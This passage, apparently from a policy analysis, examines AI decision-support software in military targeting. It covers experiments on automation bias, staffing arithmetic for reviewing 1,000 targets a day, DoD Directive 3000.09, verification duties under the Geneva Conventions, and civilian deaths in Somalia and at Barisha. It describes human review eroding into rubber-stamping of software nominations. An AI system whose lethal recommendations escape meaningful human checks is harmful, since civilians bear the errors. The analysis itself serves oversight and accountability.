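These results are strong evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars have repeated this claim without testing it, and he is right that they should have. But approving fewer of the system's recommendations does not by itself mean that participants reviewed them better. They could have approved too many strikes from both sources, even if they approved fewer from the system. Testing this would require scenarios in which some recommendations are known to be wrong, so that researchers could compare how often people refuse those with how often they refuse correct ones.

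The finding on explanations has the same problem. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations reduced aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. But if an explanation raises approval of correct and incorrect recommendations by the same amount, it makes people more trusting without making them better at catching errors.

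The experiment is also hard to reconcile with insiders' accounts that some Lavender reviews took 20 seconds. Both can be true, because an officer in a war may have orders to accept the output, unlike a study participant, who decides freely. Kahn and colleagues likewise distinguish bias in the operator from procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm too much. Training operators to be more sceptical would do little to change such procedures. Shereshevsky describes the experiment as a single study with clear limitations.

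Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested decisions to shoot. In August and September 2024, 81 Australian trainee officers, 54 in one round and 27 in another, watched short films in the role of a gunner protecting colleagues from a shelter 500 metres away. In some films, a stranger in civilian or military clothes carried a rifle or a camera. In others, a man or a woman held a gun or a phone. Some films had correct labels imitating the output of recognition software, some had wrong labels and some had none. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders required positive identification of hostile intent. A rifle alone was not enough, because civilians in the area also carried weapons.

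The labels had no significant effect, whether right or wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit this conclusion to simple scenes in which people trust their own eyes. The trainees could see the rifle or the camera, so they had little need for the label. The result is not evidence that people would be equally unaffected by a score calculated from phone records or a summary of sixty reports, because they cannot see what the software describes in those cases.

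The sample was also small, at 81 people, so an effect would have to be fairly large to show up reliably. Only four of the participants had combat experience. The researchers changed the clips after the first round, so the second round, with 27 people, did not repeat it exactly. They reasonably conclude that both the alarm about such labels and the hope that they will improve decisions may be premature.

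Other researchers survey officers about what they trust, without testing whether they catch mistakes. The US Army officer Paul Lushenko uses conjoint experiments, in which people rate descriptions of a system whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature matters. In one, described in the Modern War Institute edition of *Trust but verify*, he varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technology, including how forces would use it and who would oversee it. The Brookings edition (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power. Their trust depended on the technical specifications, how effective they thought the machines were, and regulatory oversight.

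In October 2023, Lushenko ran a similar experiment on strategic decisions, such as those in a crisis that could escalate. The participants were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate future senior commanders. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), he again found that trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. These officers are more senior than West Point cadets and closer to the people who set targeting policy. But stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour under pressure, because an officer who sincerely expresses doubts in a survey can still approve a target without opening its folder after reviewing dozens of others in a night shift.

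### A thousand targets in a day

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the US military struck more than 1,000 targets. Dividing the seconds in a day by 1,000 gives one target every 86 seconds, which is how long a single reviewer would have for each if he never slept. Several reviewers can work at the same time, however:

time per target = (reviewers on duty × hours) / targets

If 20 people are on duty around the clock to review 1,000 targets a day, each target can get 28.8 minutes of one person's time. Keeping 20 on duty takes 60 people working eight-hour shifts. A team of only 20, each working eight hours a day, could give each target 9.6 minutes.

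These averages don't show where the bottleneck in the process is. The staffing figures in the table are invented, and are based on the assumption that every target has to pass each group within the same 24 hours.

| Who checks every target | People on duty | Time for each target |
|---|---:|---:|
| Analysts | 20 | 28.8 minutes |
| Legal advisers | 5 | 7.2 minutes |
| Commander | 1 | 86 seconds |

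Adding analysts does not help the commander review recommendations. That may be acceptable if the commander's job is to weigh a case that others have examined thoroughly, but it is a problem if the analysts assume the commander will catch what they missed. A force can delegate engagement authority to more officers, but it then needs more officers experienced enough to use it.

If staff had checked 800 of the 1,000 targets before the war, the 20 analysts would have 2.4 hours for each of the other 200. But then nobody would look at the 800 again, and Minab showed how badly an old record can mislead. A force with enough analyst time should spend ten minutes checking a recent picture of each of the 800, which would take 133 hours of work and leave 1.7 hours for each new target.

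With enough staff, people can verify 1,000 targets in a day. If each target takes two hours to check, 250 people can do it in one eight-hour shift. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) describes the first day in Iran as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. If scale refers to targets, the military attacked more than 500 in Iraq without today's software, though with a much larger staff. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of US military interventions, claims that people cannot verify enough targets to carry out 1,000 strikes a day. This is wrong as a general claim, but plausible for a small staff working only with what the software presents.

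By some accounts, the staff has become much smaller. A study by Probasco compared 20 people using Maven with a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a passage from the same study that lists "seeking permission" and "granting permission" among the inefficiencies of working by hand. Sending a request by computer instead of by telephone does no harm, but giving people less time to consider it may.

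### What strike counts leave out

*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, urges governments to ask how AI shapes what commanders see and how they exercise judgement. Governments can't learn either from the number of strikes. The table compares two forces that each strike 1,000 targets in a day and receive recommendations of which 5% are wrong. Force A approves every recommendation, while reviewers in force B refuse about 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones.

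| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recommendations reviewed | 1,000 | 1,063 |
| Wrong recommendations refused | 0 | 42 |
| Correct recommendations refused | 0 | 21 |
| Targets struck | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong targets struck | 50 | 11 |

The two forces can't be told apart by the number of strikes they carry out, although Force A strikes more than four times as many wrong targets. Force B needs only 63 extra recommendations to reach the same number of strikes, so good review need not slow a campaign much if the force has enough reviewers.

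Judging the quality of review requires knowing how often reviewers refuse recommendations that are known to be wrong. The share of all recommendations they refuse would be more informative than the strike count, but a low share could mean either that reviewers approve everything or that the software is nearly always right. The average review time can also mislead, because a person can spend half an hour rereading a false record.

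### Training, explanations and the screen

Reviewers can become worse at catching errors as the software improves. Lyell and Coiera (2016), in a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, report that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A person who has found no mistakes in a week is likely to stop looking for them. This can cancel much of the benefit of improving the software. In an invented example, software errs 10% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of all recommendations are wrong and get through. If the software's error rate falls fivefold to 2%, but reviewers then catch only 20% of the errors, 1.6% still get through.

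Katrina Manson's account of the artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" may be an example of this process. He was sceptical at first, so the problem was probably not excessive faith in computers from the start. It is unclear from the account whether the targets he accepted were wrong, or whether others checked them afterwards. His behaviour changed over time, which an experiment lasting 12 or 20 minutes cannot reproduce. Researchers would have to follow the same operators over weeks to study such a change.

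Explanations help only if they give the reviewer something to check. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically and verify results independently. Explanations that are too simple or take too much effort to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, the explanation "launcher, because of its shape" adds nothing to the label. If the software instead marks the supposed launch tube in the picture, the analyst can see if it is actually a drainpipe.

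The aircraft experiment suggests another change to the screen, which is to hide the software's label until analysts have given their own judgement. This takes longer and works only where people can judge the evidence without help. A force could do it for a random tenth of its targets and compare the results. If analysts call a site "unclear" without the label and "military" with it, they are probably relying on the label instead of judging the evidence themselves.

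Designers can also make a recommendation easier or harder to reject. A screen with one large "accept" button and a form of twelve fields behind "reject" will encourage reviewers to accept. A neutral design would require the same effort for both, for example by always asking which piece of evidence was decisive. To reduce errors of omission, the screen could show the limits of what the software examined, such as the date of the latest picture, the databases it did not search and the parts of the area hidden by cloud.

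Training has wide support. Nadibaidze and colleagues, for example, recommend practical guidance and training to keep people assessing algorithms critically. But the experiments provide little evidence on which training works. The West Point results come from comparing two existing groups, not from randomly assigning cadets to take a course or go without it. Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason to test a short course before giving it to everybody.

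Wood and Rebera argue that good judgement cannot be reduced to rules, and that armed forces should train character and intuition as well as technical knowledge. They also suggest treating judgement as a finite resource, which would support limits on how many targets one person reviews in a shift. They are probably right that no manual can list everything an experienced officer notices, but a force can still measure whether the training has worked. It can mix old cases with known errors into an exercise and record how often reviewers reject them. With 20 planted errors and a catch rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points, which is too wide to compare two training courses. Using 200 planted errors reduces the margin to under 6 points, but requires many reviewers or several weeks of testing.

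## Where support ends and the decision to attack begins

An officer who accepts every recommendation from an AI system still formally makes every decision to attack. US policy distinguishes decision support from an autonomous weapon by whether a person or the system selects the target. International humanitarian law places duties on the people who plan an attack as well as on those who order it, whatever software they use, and does not make this distinction.

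### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the latest update and noted that states have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

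| Category | Who selects the target | Example | Review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon | A munition that searches an area for one model of tank | Before development and again before fielding |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | A Patriot battery in automatic mode | Not if it defends bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles |
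| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator | A missile that homes in on a tank the operator picked | No |
| Software that is not a weapon system | Outside the directive | Maven, on the usual reading | No |

"Target selection" here means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, for engagement. An operator who sends out a munition to attack any tank of a certain model has chosen only a class of targets, not a specific group, so the weapon selects the target.

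Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if it finds, tracks and identifies possible targets, points them out to the operator, ranks the selected ones and times the shot, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select. The directive has no rule on how long the operator must look at a target, or on whether the software's label is enough evidence. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, contains a provision that would require the defence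 secretary to report waivers.

Oddly, the 2023 directive requires the Pentagon to design a missile that homes in on one tank so that the relevant staff can audit its data sources, but sets no such requirement for the software that put the tank on the target list. The directive also requires rigorous testing of AI inside weapons, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates the gap when it reports that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI. The Pentagon's general principles for AI do apply to targeting software, but they are much less specific than the directive.

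The directive's text may soon change. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the directive's categories, and recommends tightening the definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

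The CSIS proposal might change less than it seems to. If Maven and the weapons it helps to assign counted as one system, and a person still approved each target, that system would presumably be a semi-autonomous weapon and so would not need senior review. But it would have to meet the directive's standards for testing, auditing and screen design, which would help the people who check its output.

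According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, a new chapter in the Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Whether the AI is still giving support depends on the action it initiates. If it sends a drone to take a second look at a barn, it is. If it starts an attack that goes ahead unless somebody objects, the weapon is autonomous under the 2023 definitions, however closely a person monitors it. The chapter also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, but it does not provide the ethical guidelines it calls for.

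### Direct and indirect paths to harm

Blanchard and Bruun write that a false identification can lead directly to an attack in an autonomous weapon, but only indirectly in decision support, where a person has to act on the mistake first. The two uses need different safeguards. Users of an autonomous weapon make their legal assessment before they switch it on, so the danger is that the situation changes afterwards. They can limit the types of target and where and how long the weapon operates, and keep a way to stop it. Users of decision support need to be able to question, correct or disregard the software's output. Anthropic's ban on using Claude for autonomous warfare makes much the same distinction.

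Blanchard and Bruun warn that if operators passively approve recommendations, armed forces are using decision support as a "de facto" autonomous weapon. They think whether a system counts as decision support or an autonomous weapon depends less on the software than on how a force sets it up and uses it, including who has to authorise an attack and whether the software is connected to a weapon. In some experimental programs, AI can already cue a weapons platform automatically for the user, which leaves little time to notice an error.

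### Four ways to choose a target

The table applies the distinction to four cases.

| Case | Who chose the target | On what evidence | Was refusal practicable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst investigates a lead | The analyst, in a place that software picked | New images and reports | Yes |
| A commander approves a ranked list in bulk | The staff if they checked each entry, otherwise mostly the software | The target files | For the list as a whole, but hardly for a single entry |
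| An operator picks a target that a drone then follows | The operator | Live video | Yes, until the operator loses contact with the drone |
| A commander approves a class of targets in advance | Whoever or whatever assigns individuals to the class | A legal analysis of the class, and separate evidence on each individual | Only if somebody examines the individual before the attack |

Software flags a warehouse as a possible rocket store. An analyst requests new drone images, sees workers loading sacks of flour and closes the lead. She needs nobody's permission to drop it, and her evidence is better than the software's. Here the software only supports her decision, but it still influences which targets she finds. If all its leads come from one district, all her targets will be there.

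If a commander approves 200 ranked targets in a one-hour meeting, each gets an average of 18 seconds. This isn't improper in itself, since commanders approved long lists before they had AI. If analysts have investigated every entry as thoroughly as they investigated the warehouse, they chose the targets and the commander is judging priorities. But if they merely passed on the software's nominations, no person chose target number 137, even though someone with engagement authority approved it. The commander can remove it from the list but has no reason to prefer number 138, and rejecting the entire list would delay the next day's operations. Hours may still pass between the meeting and the attack, and a pilot may notice something in that time.

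An operator sees a truck on a drone's live video and marks it as the target. The enemy then jams the radio link, and the drone follows the truck and strikes it without further contact. The drone is semi-autonomous under the directive because it only guides itself to a target that the operator selected. The operator saw what he was attacking, but once the link is jammed he can't call off the strike if a bus pulls alongside the truck. The tracker may also switch to a similar truck, so that the drone hits a vehicle nobody selected. For missiles that find their target after launch, the directive relies on tactics that maximize the chance that only selected targets are in the missile's view.

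A commander can decide in advance that all active members of an armed group are lawful targets. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) calls this collective legal qualification. US forces do this when they declare a group hostile. Troops may then attack its members as soon as they have positively identified them. The commander has approved the group as a target but has not chosen any individual. If a soldier sees a man fire a mortar, the soldier chooses him as a target. But if software assigns a man to the group because of his phone records, and an officer checks only that he is male, the software has largely determined the choice.

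The directive treats two versions of this last case differently. A munition that searches an area and attacks anything that fits an approved class is an autonomous weapon, and three senior officials normally have to approve it twice. The directive does not apply to software that searches a population for members of an approved class if an officer clicks on each name. The click is a real difference, but the officer may know no more about the individual than the munition's operator does. A weapon's autonomy is therefore a poor measure of how much choice a person exercised. The drone operator exercised more choice over his target than a commander who approved 200 entries without checking them.

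### A commander's decision and the choices before it

Some military analysts, including David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, hold that decision support is fundamentally different from an autonomous weapon because a commander decides whether to attack. Pentagon officials agree, and one told Bloomberg, in a story NDTV carried, that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

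There are good arguments for this view. A commander can refuse an attack for reasons that played no part in the software's output, such as ceasefire talks due to start that evening. Staff officers have always decided which targets reach the commander, and nobody concludes that the staff ordered the attack. Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments were more reluctant to approve a system's recommendations than recommendations from human intelligence officers. A law that treated every program with some influence on targeting as a weapon would have to cover maps and spreadsheets.

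One weakness in the comparison with staff officers is that an analyst who plans an attack has legal duties of her own, which software does not. When software takes over her work, the process loses one of the people responsible for verifying the target, unless the force gives that duty to somebody else. The argument also shows only who authorised an attack, which hardly anyone disputes, and not who picked the target.

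Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that such systems do more than assist. Using the reported Israeli systems as a case study, they argue that AI increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Their case is most persuasive for the second and fourth examples above. By the time the commander sees a target, people or software have already settled what counts as a member, which evidence is in the file and which alternatives fell below the cut-off, so a commander who judges the file well can still attack the wrong person.

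Dorsey and Bo's case study relies on reports that the Israeli military partly disputes, and it shares their limits. The influence of a system on a decision also varies. A system that nominates a target has not constrained the commander if an independent analyst then investigates the target. Dorsey and Bo's conclusion that regulators should look beyond autonomous weapons does not depend on calling decision support a weapon.

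The ICRC takes a position between these two. It accepts tools that inform human judgement but rejects using them to replace it, because the law requires judgements that depend on the circumstances of each attack, such as whether a bridge offers a definite military advantage today or whether the expected deaths of six civilians would be excessive. A pattern in past data cannot settle these questions. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC and other experts worry that decision support may weaken people's ability to make such judgements. The difficulty with the ICRC's position is that informing and replacing look the same from outside, since in both cases a recommendation appears on the screen and an officer approves it.

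An armed force could measure the difference in an exercise by giving two teams the same sensor data and commander's guidance but different rankings from the software. The software is doing much of the selecting if each team's targets follow its ranking, and is informing the teams if they choose nearly the same targets anyway. No armed force appears to have published such a test.

Others argue that well-designed tools can help forces comply with the law. Blanchard and Bruun mention proposals to map critical infrastructure, such as water supplies and power lines, so that planners can better estimate the harm an attack would do to civilians. This is compatible with Dorsey and Bo's concern, because software with enough influence over a decision to cause a wrongful attack also has enough to prevent one.

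### The duty to verify

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but Wolf thinks the rule is probably also customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified it. In September 2026, negotiators removed a requirement for human verification of AI-selected targets from a UN draft, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*. The removal does not affect the existing duty under Article 57.

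Because the duty covers planners, it can arise long before a commander sees a recommendation. Wolf divides the use of AI-DSS into stages and argues that people must take precautions at all of them:

- Legal qualification: deciding which people or objects, or which classes of them, may lawfully be attacked. A lawyer can check here that "member" does not include civil servants.
- Method: deciding whether soldiers, analysts or software will assign individuals to the class.
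- Features: deciding which facts to use. A force could drop frequent changes of address once the population is fleeing.
- Classification: assigning each individual to the class or leaving them out, which includes setting the threshold.
- Identification and location: establishing that the person or object about to be attacked is the one on the list.

The stages come from Wolf, and the examples are only there to illustrate them. Most discussion of AI and verification concerns the person at the screen, for instance how many seconds they have. Wolf points out that precautions outside that person's control are possible and sometimes necessary. A careful officer at the last stage cannot fix a bad definition from the first, because he will be checking each person against it.

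"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A crew with a missile coming towards it may have only seconds, enough for a quick look at the radar. Planners who prepare an attack on a building days in advance can do much more. If they lack time only because their own side has set a high daily number of targets, it is much harder to argue that further checks were not feasible.

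How much checking is feasible does not depend on how confident the planners already are. Suppose a commander is 98% certain that a building is a weapons store, and an idle drone could look at it within five minutes. She should send the drone, because the treaty requires every feasible check and the building could still be a clinic. Even after making every feasible check, she may be so unsure that she has to call off the attack.

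### The reasonable commander and the civilian in doubt

Courts judge a decision to attack by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. An early precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that did not come. In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary on the facts as he saw them. In the *Galić* case of 2003, about the siege of Sarajevo, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal applied a more objective standard, asking whether a reasonable person in the attacker's circumstances could have believed that the victim was a combatant.

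A reasonable commander needs some idea of how often the software is wrong in the conditions where she is using it, though she need not understand how a neural network works. Nobody could reasonably order an attack on the word of an informant whose record was completely unknown, and a score of 0.94 from software that nobody has tested in snow is a similarly weak basis for an attack in snow. Commanders therefore have a legal reason to ask for precision and calibration figures, and developers have a reason to provide them.

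The standard is harder to apply when the armed force has the information but the commander does not. At Minab, an analyst's remark about changes at the site never reached the target database. The commander who approved the strike may have acted reasonably given what was in the file, but that would not show that the planners did everything feasible, since they could have looked at a recent image or a business listing.

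Additional Protocol I also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a person is a civilian and that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. States disagree about how much doubt is enough. The United Kingdom declared that the presumption for people applies only where substantial doubt remains after commanders have assessed the available information. The US law of war manual has included a similar presumption for people and objects since July 2023.

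Software can undermine this presumption in two ways. One is through the threshold. If everyone with a score above 80 goes on the list, whoever chose 80 has decided how much doubt is acceptable for the whole population. If officers in Gaza accepted lower scores when they were short of targets, as Abraham's source B. said, they let the demand for targets determine how much doubt they accepted, which nothing in the law allows.

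The other problem is that a label without caveats hides doubt. A reviewer who reads "naval facility" has no reason to apply the legal presumption that a school is civilian when its use is in doubt. "Naval facility, last confirmed in 2013" would give the reviewer a reason. A database entry normally keeps its military label until somebody proves it wrong, which reverses the legal presumption for any building whose use may have changed.

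### Whether an AI output can verify a target

The output that nominates a target cannot verify it. If Lavender gives a man a score of 90, an officer who rereads that score before the strike learns nothing new about him. A separate output can contribute to verification if it adds evidence about that particular target.

Suppose planners think a compound is equally likely to be a base or a school. They run a program on a new satellite image, and tests have shown that it reports signs of civilian use at 80% of schools and 10% of bases. If it reports no such signs, the odds that the compound is a base increase by a factor of

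P(no report | base) / P(no report | school) = 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5

so the probability that it is a base rises from 50% to 82%. That is useful evidence, but there is still an 18% chance that the compound is a school, and an analyst could look at the same image in a few minutes. The planners have therefore not done everything feasible.

The calculation also requires error rates from similar places. If the program learned what schools look like in a country where they have large car parks, it may find signs of civilian use at far fewer than 80% of Iranian schools. Finding no such signs would then be much weaker evidence that a building is not a school. The output also has to address the right question, since confirming a man's identity does not confirm his role.

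According to Blanchard and Bruun, it is widely accepted that the law does not prohibit people from relying on automated tools for parts of these assessments, but this reliance has limits because people must retain agency in targeting decisions. On this view, an AI output can be one piece of evidence, like a radar reading, while a person decides whether all the evidence together is enough. In air defence against missiles, where the objects are distinctive and there are only seconds to act, that person may reasonably rely almost entirely on the machine. The same reliance would be hard to defend when software has picked out a man based on his contacts.

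### When AI is itself a feasible precaution

The duty to do everything feasible can also be a reason to use AI. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 planned targets are wrong. An analyst takes ten minutes to check a target against a recent image and notices 80% of the errors. A screening program flags 80% of the wrong targets and 10% of the correct ones, or 135 in all. The table compares three ways of using the analysts' time, assuming that they are as likely to notice an error in a flagged target as in any other.

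| What analysts check | Time needed | Wrong targets found |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 1,000 targets | 167 hours | 40 |
| 135 targets at random | 22.5 hours | 5 |
| The 135 targets that the program flags | 22.5 hours | 32 |

If the force has 167 hours of analysts' time before the attack, it should check everything. This takes about four hours of work for each wrongful attack prevented, which would be hard to dismiss as impracticable. If the force has only 22.5 hours, its analysts can find six times as many errors with the program as without it. A force that had such a program and knew that it worked, but did not use it, would arguably not be doing everything feasible. The treaty probably does not oblige a poorer state to buy one, because feasibility depends on what the attack's planners have.

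The program would have to be used in addition to existing checks, because ten of the 865 targets it did not flag are wrong. Staff who treat all 865 as cleared may drop a check that would have caught some of those ten.

Using such software also affects how a court might judge the commander. If the program flags a compound because its record is ten years old, that warning becomes part of the information available to her. She may still have good reasons to attack, such as missiles about to leave the site, but she cannot claim that she had no sign of a problem. The same is true of the commanders who reportedly set aside alerts before the Minab strike.

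## What is known about the effect on civilian harm

Targeting software can prevent civilian deaths by catching a mistaken target, or cause them by labeling a bus as a tank. The day after the Minab school strike, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Is AI already killing people by accident* that nobody will really know whether AI helps or hurts until the military does empirical studies of collateral damage. He thinks the answer may differ by task. For example, AI might help with logistics but make more errors in targeting.

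### How AI could lower or raise harm

AI could reduce civilian harm by finding what staff miss. A detector can count the people in a courtyard in every frame of a drone video, including frames no analyst watches. Other programs can compare pictures of a building from different years, or check a building labelled as military against a business directory. Software that gathers the files on a target also leaves staff more time to judge them.

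These benefits depend on how a force uses the software. According to Semafor's sources, human reviewers normally check planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any that look odd for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. Under this procedure, the software examines only sites that a person already doubts, so it would not catch a school that the reviewers took for a barracks.

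If software cuts the work on a target from 60 minutes to 20, an analyst can use the other 40 minutes to check that target or to process two more. After US strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the benefit of algorithms is speed, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026).

AI could increase harm if commanders use its speed to attack more targets and spend less time on each. Airwars found that the first days of bombing in Iran hit far more sites than any recent US or Israeli campaign. According to Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, warns that rushed military AI could cause excessive civilian harm even when people check the targets, because they may defer to the software. It also fears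 that soldiers who see people as points on a screen will become desensitised to killing them. The experiments on deference gave mixed results and did not test desensitisation.

Software can also repeat one error across many attacks. If ten analysts review 100 vehicles each and one of them mistakes crane lorries for launchers, the mistake affects 100 reviews. The same mistake in a program that all ten rely on affects 1,000. A correction to the program applies just as widely, so the damage depends largely on how many attacks happen before someone finds the error.

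### Harm per attack and total harm

Both arguments can be right about the same campaign, because

total deaths = number of attacks × deaths per attack

| | Attacks | Civilian deaths per attack | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| With AI | 300 | 0.3 | 90 |

Suppose a military goes from 100 attacks to 300, while average civilian deaths per attack fall from 0.5 to 0.3. Each attack kills 40% fewer civilians on average, but total deaths rise by 80%, from 50 to 90. With three times as many attacks, the total would fall only if deaths per attack dropped below about 0.17. A manufacturer advertising the drop per attack and a critic objecting to the 40 additional deaths would both be telling the truth. The legal rule of proportionality does not resolve their disagreement, because it applies to each attack and sets no limit on total civilian deaths in a campaign.

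The result can change again over a longer period. If a force carries out 100 attacks a month for a year, at 0.5 civilian deaths each, it kills 600 civilians. If it carries out 300 a month at 0.3 deaths each and the war ends after four months, it kills 360. Supporters of faster targeting may have this lower total in mind, but it depends on the faster attacks ending the war sooner. Software that keeps supplying new targets could also let a force continue bombing after it has attacked everything on its original list.

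### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, the news site The Intercept and Airwars published an analysis of casualty records from Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before Maven's computer vision arrived there with the two years after. The version on Airwars' site, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), draws on Katrina Manson's book and places the arrival in December 2017 at Baledogle, an air base that housed US special forces. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the main figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

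| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths rose both in total and per strike. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher rate.

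The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by about six percentage points, but this finding is less certain. There were so few strikes that the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

The strength of the evidence for each death is also unclear. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a civilian death toll of 91 to 167 since 2007, counting incidents that the US military has confirmed or for which Airwars considers the reporting fair. The minimum counts in the new analysis total 104 deaths in only four years, so it probably includes incidents with weaker evidence, unless Airwars has revised its records.

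The biggest difficulty is that the rules for US strikes changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that for most of the Obama years, US forces could target only those suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab whom they judged a threat to the United States. The new directive let them kill anyone they deemed a member. It also loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

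Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths in each. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 US and US-led air operations in four countries, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism. The investigation also links civilian harm to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm they may accept.

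The directive came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period mixes strikes under the old and new rules. A better comparison would be between April to November 2017, when the new rules applied but Maven was not yet in use, and 2018 and 2019. This would be possible because Airwars dates its incidents, but eight months may contain too few strikes to support a conclusion.

After Maven arrived at the base, the special operators there at first disconnected it, so some of the 153 later strikes may have involved no AI. The number of strikes that used AI is classified.

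Manson reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high".

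Shabibi finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He does not claim that Maven caused the rise, and he considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The figures are consistent with Maven having either reduced or increased harm. For example, the new rules alone might have raised deaths per strike to 0.6, with Maven lowering them to 0.52, or the rules might have raised them to 0.45, with Maven adding the rest.

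### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of their surveillance covered his compound. Shabibi, again citing Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

He says the vehicle was a van with three men in it. Helicopter fire killed two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and the survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat says they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

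NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) describes the attack using a confidential Pentagon report that NPR obtained through a lawsuit. At 11:26 p.m., troops saw the van approach a junction and turn towards the compound. They watched it drive 165 metres without trying to stop it. At 11:27, an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van and then hit it. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour, the driver had only two or three seconds to react. At that speed, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to drive the 165 metres, so the troops could have fired a warning early enough for the driver to stop. They had fired two volleys near the village earlier in the raid to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat says the three men saw no such warning.

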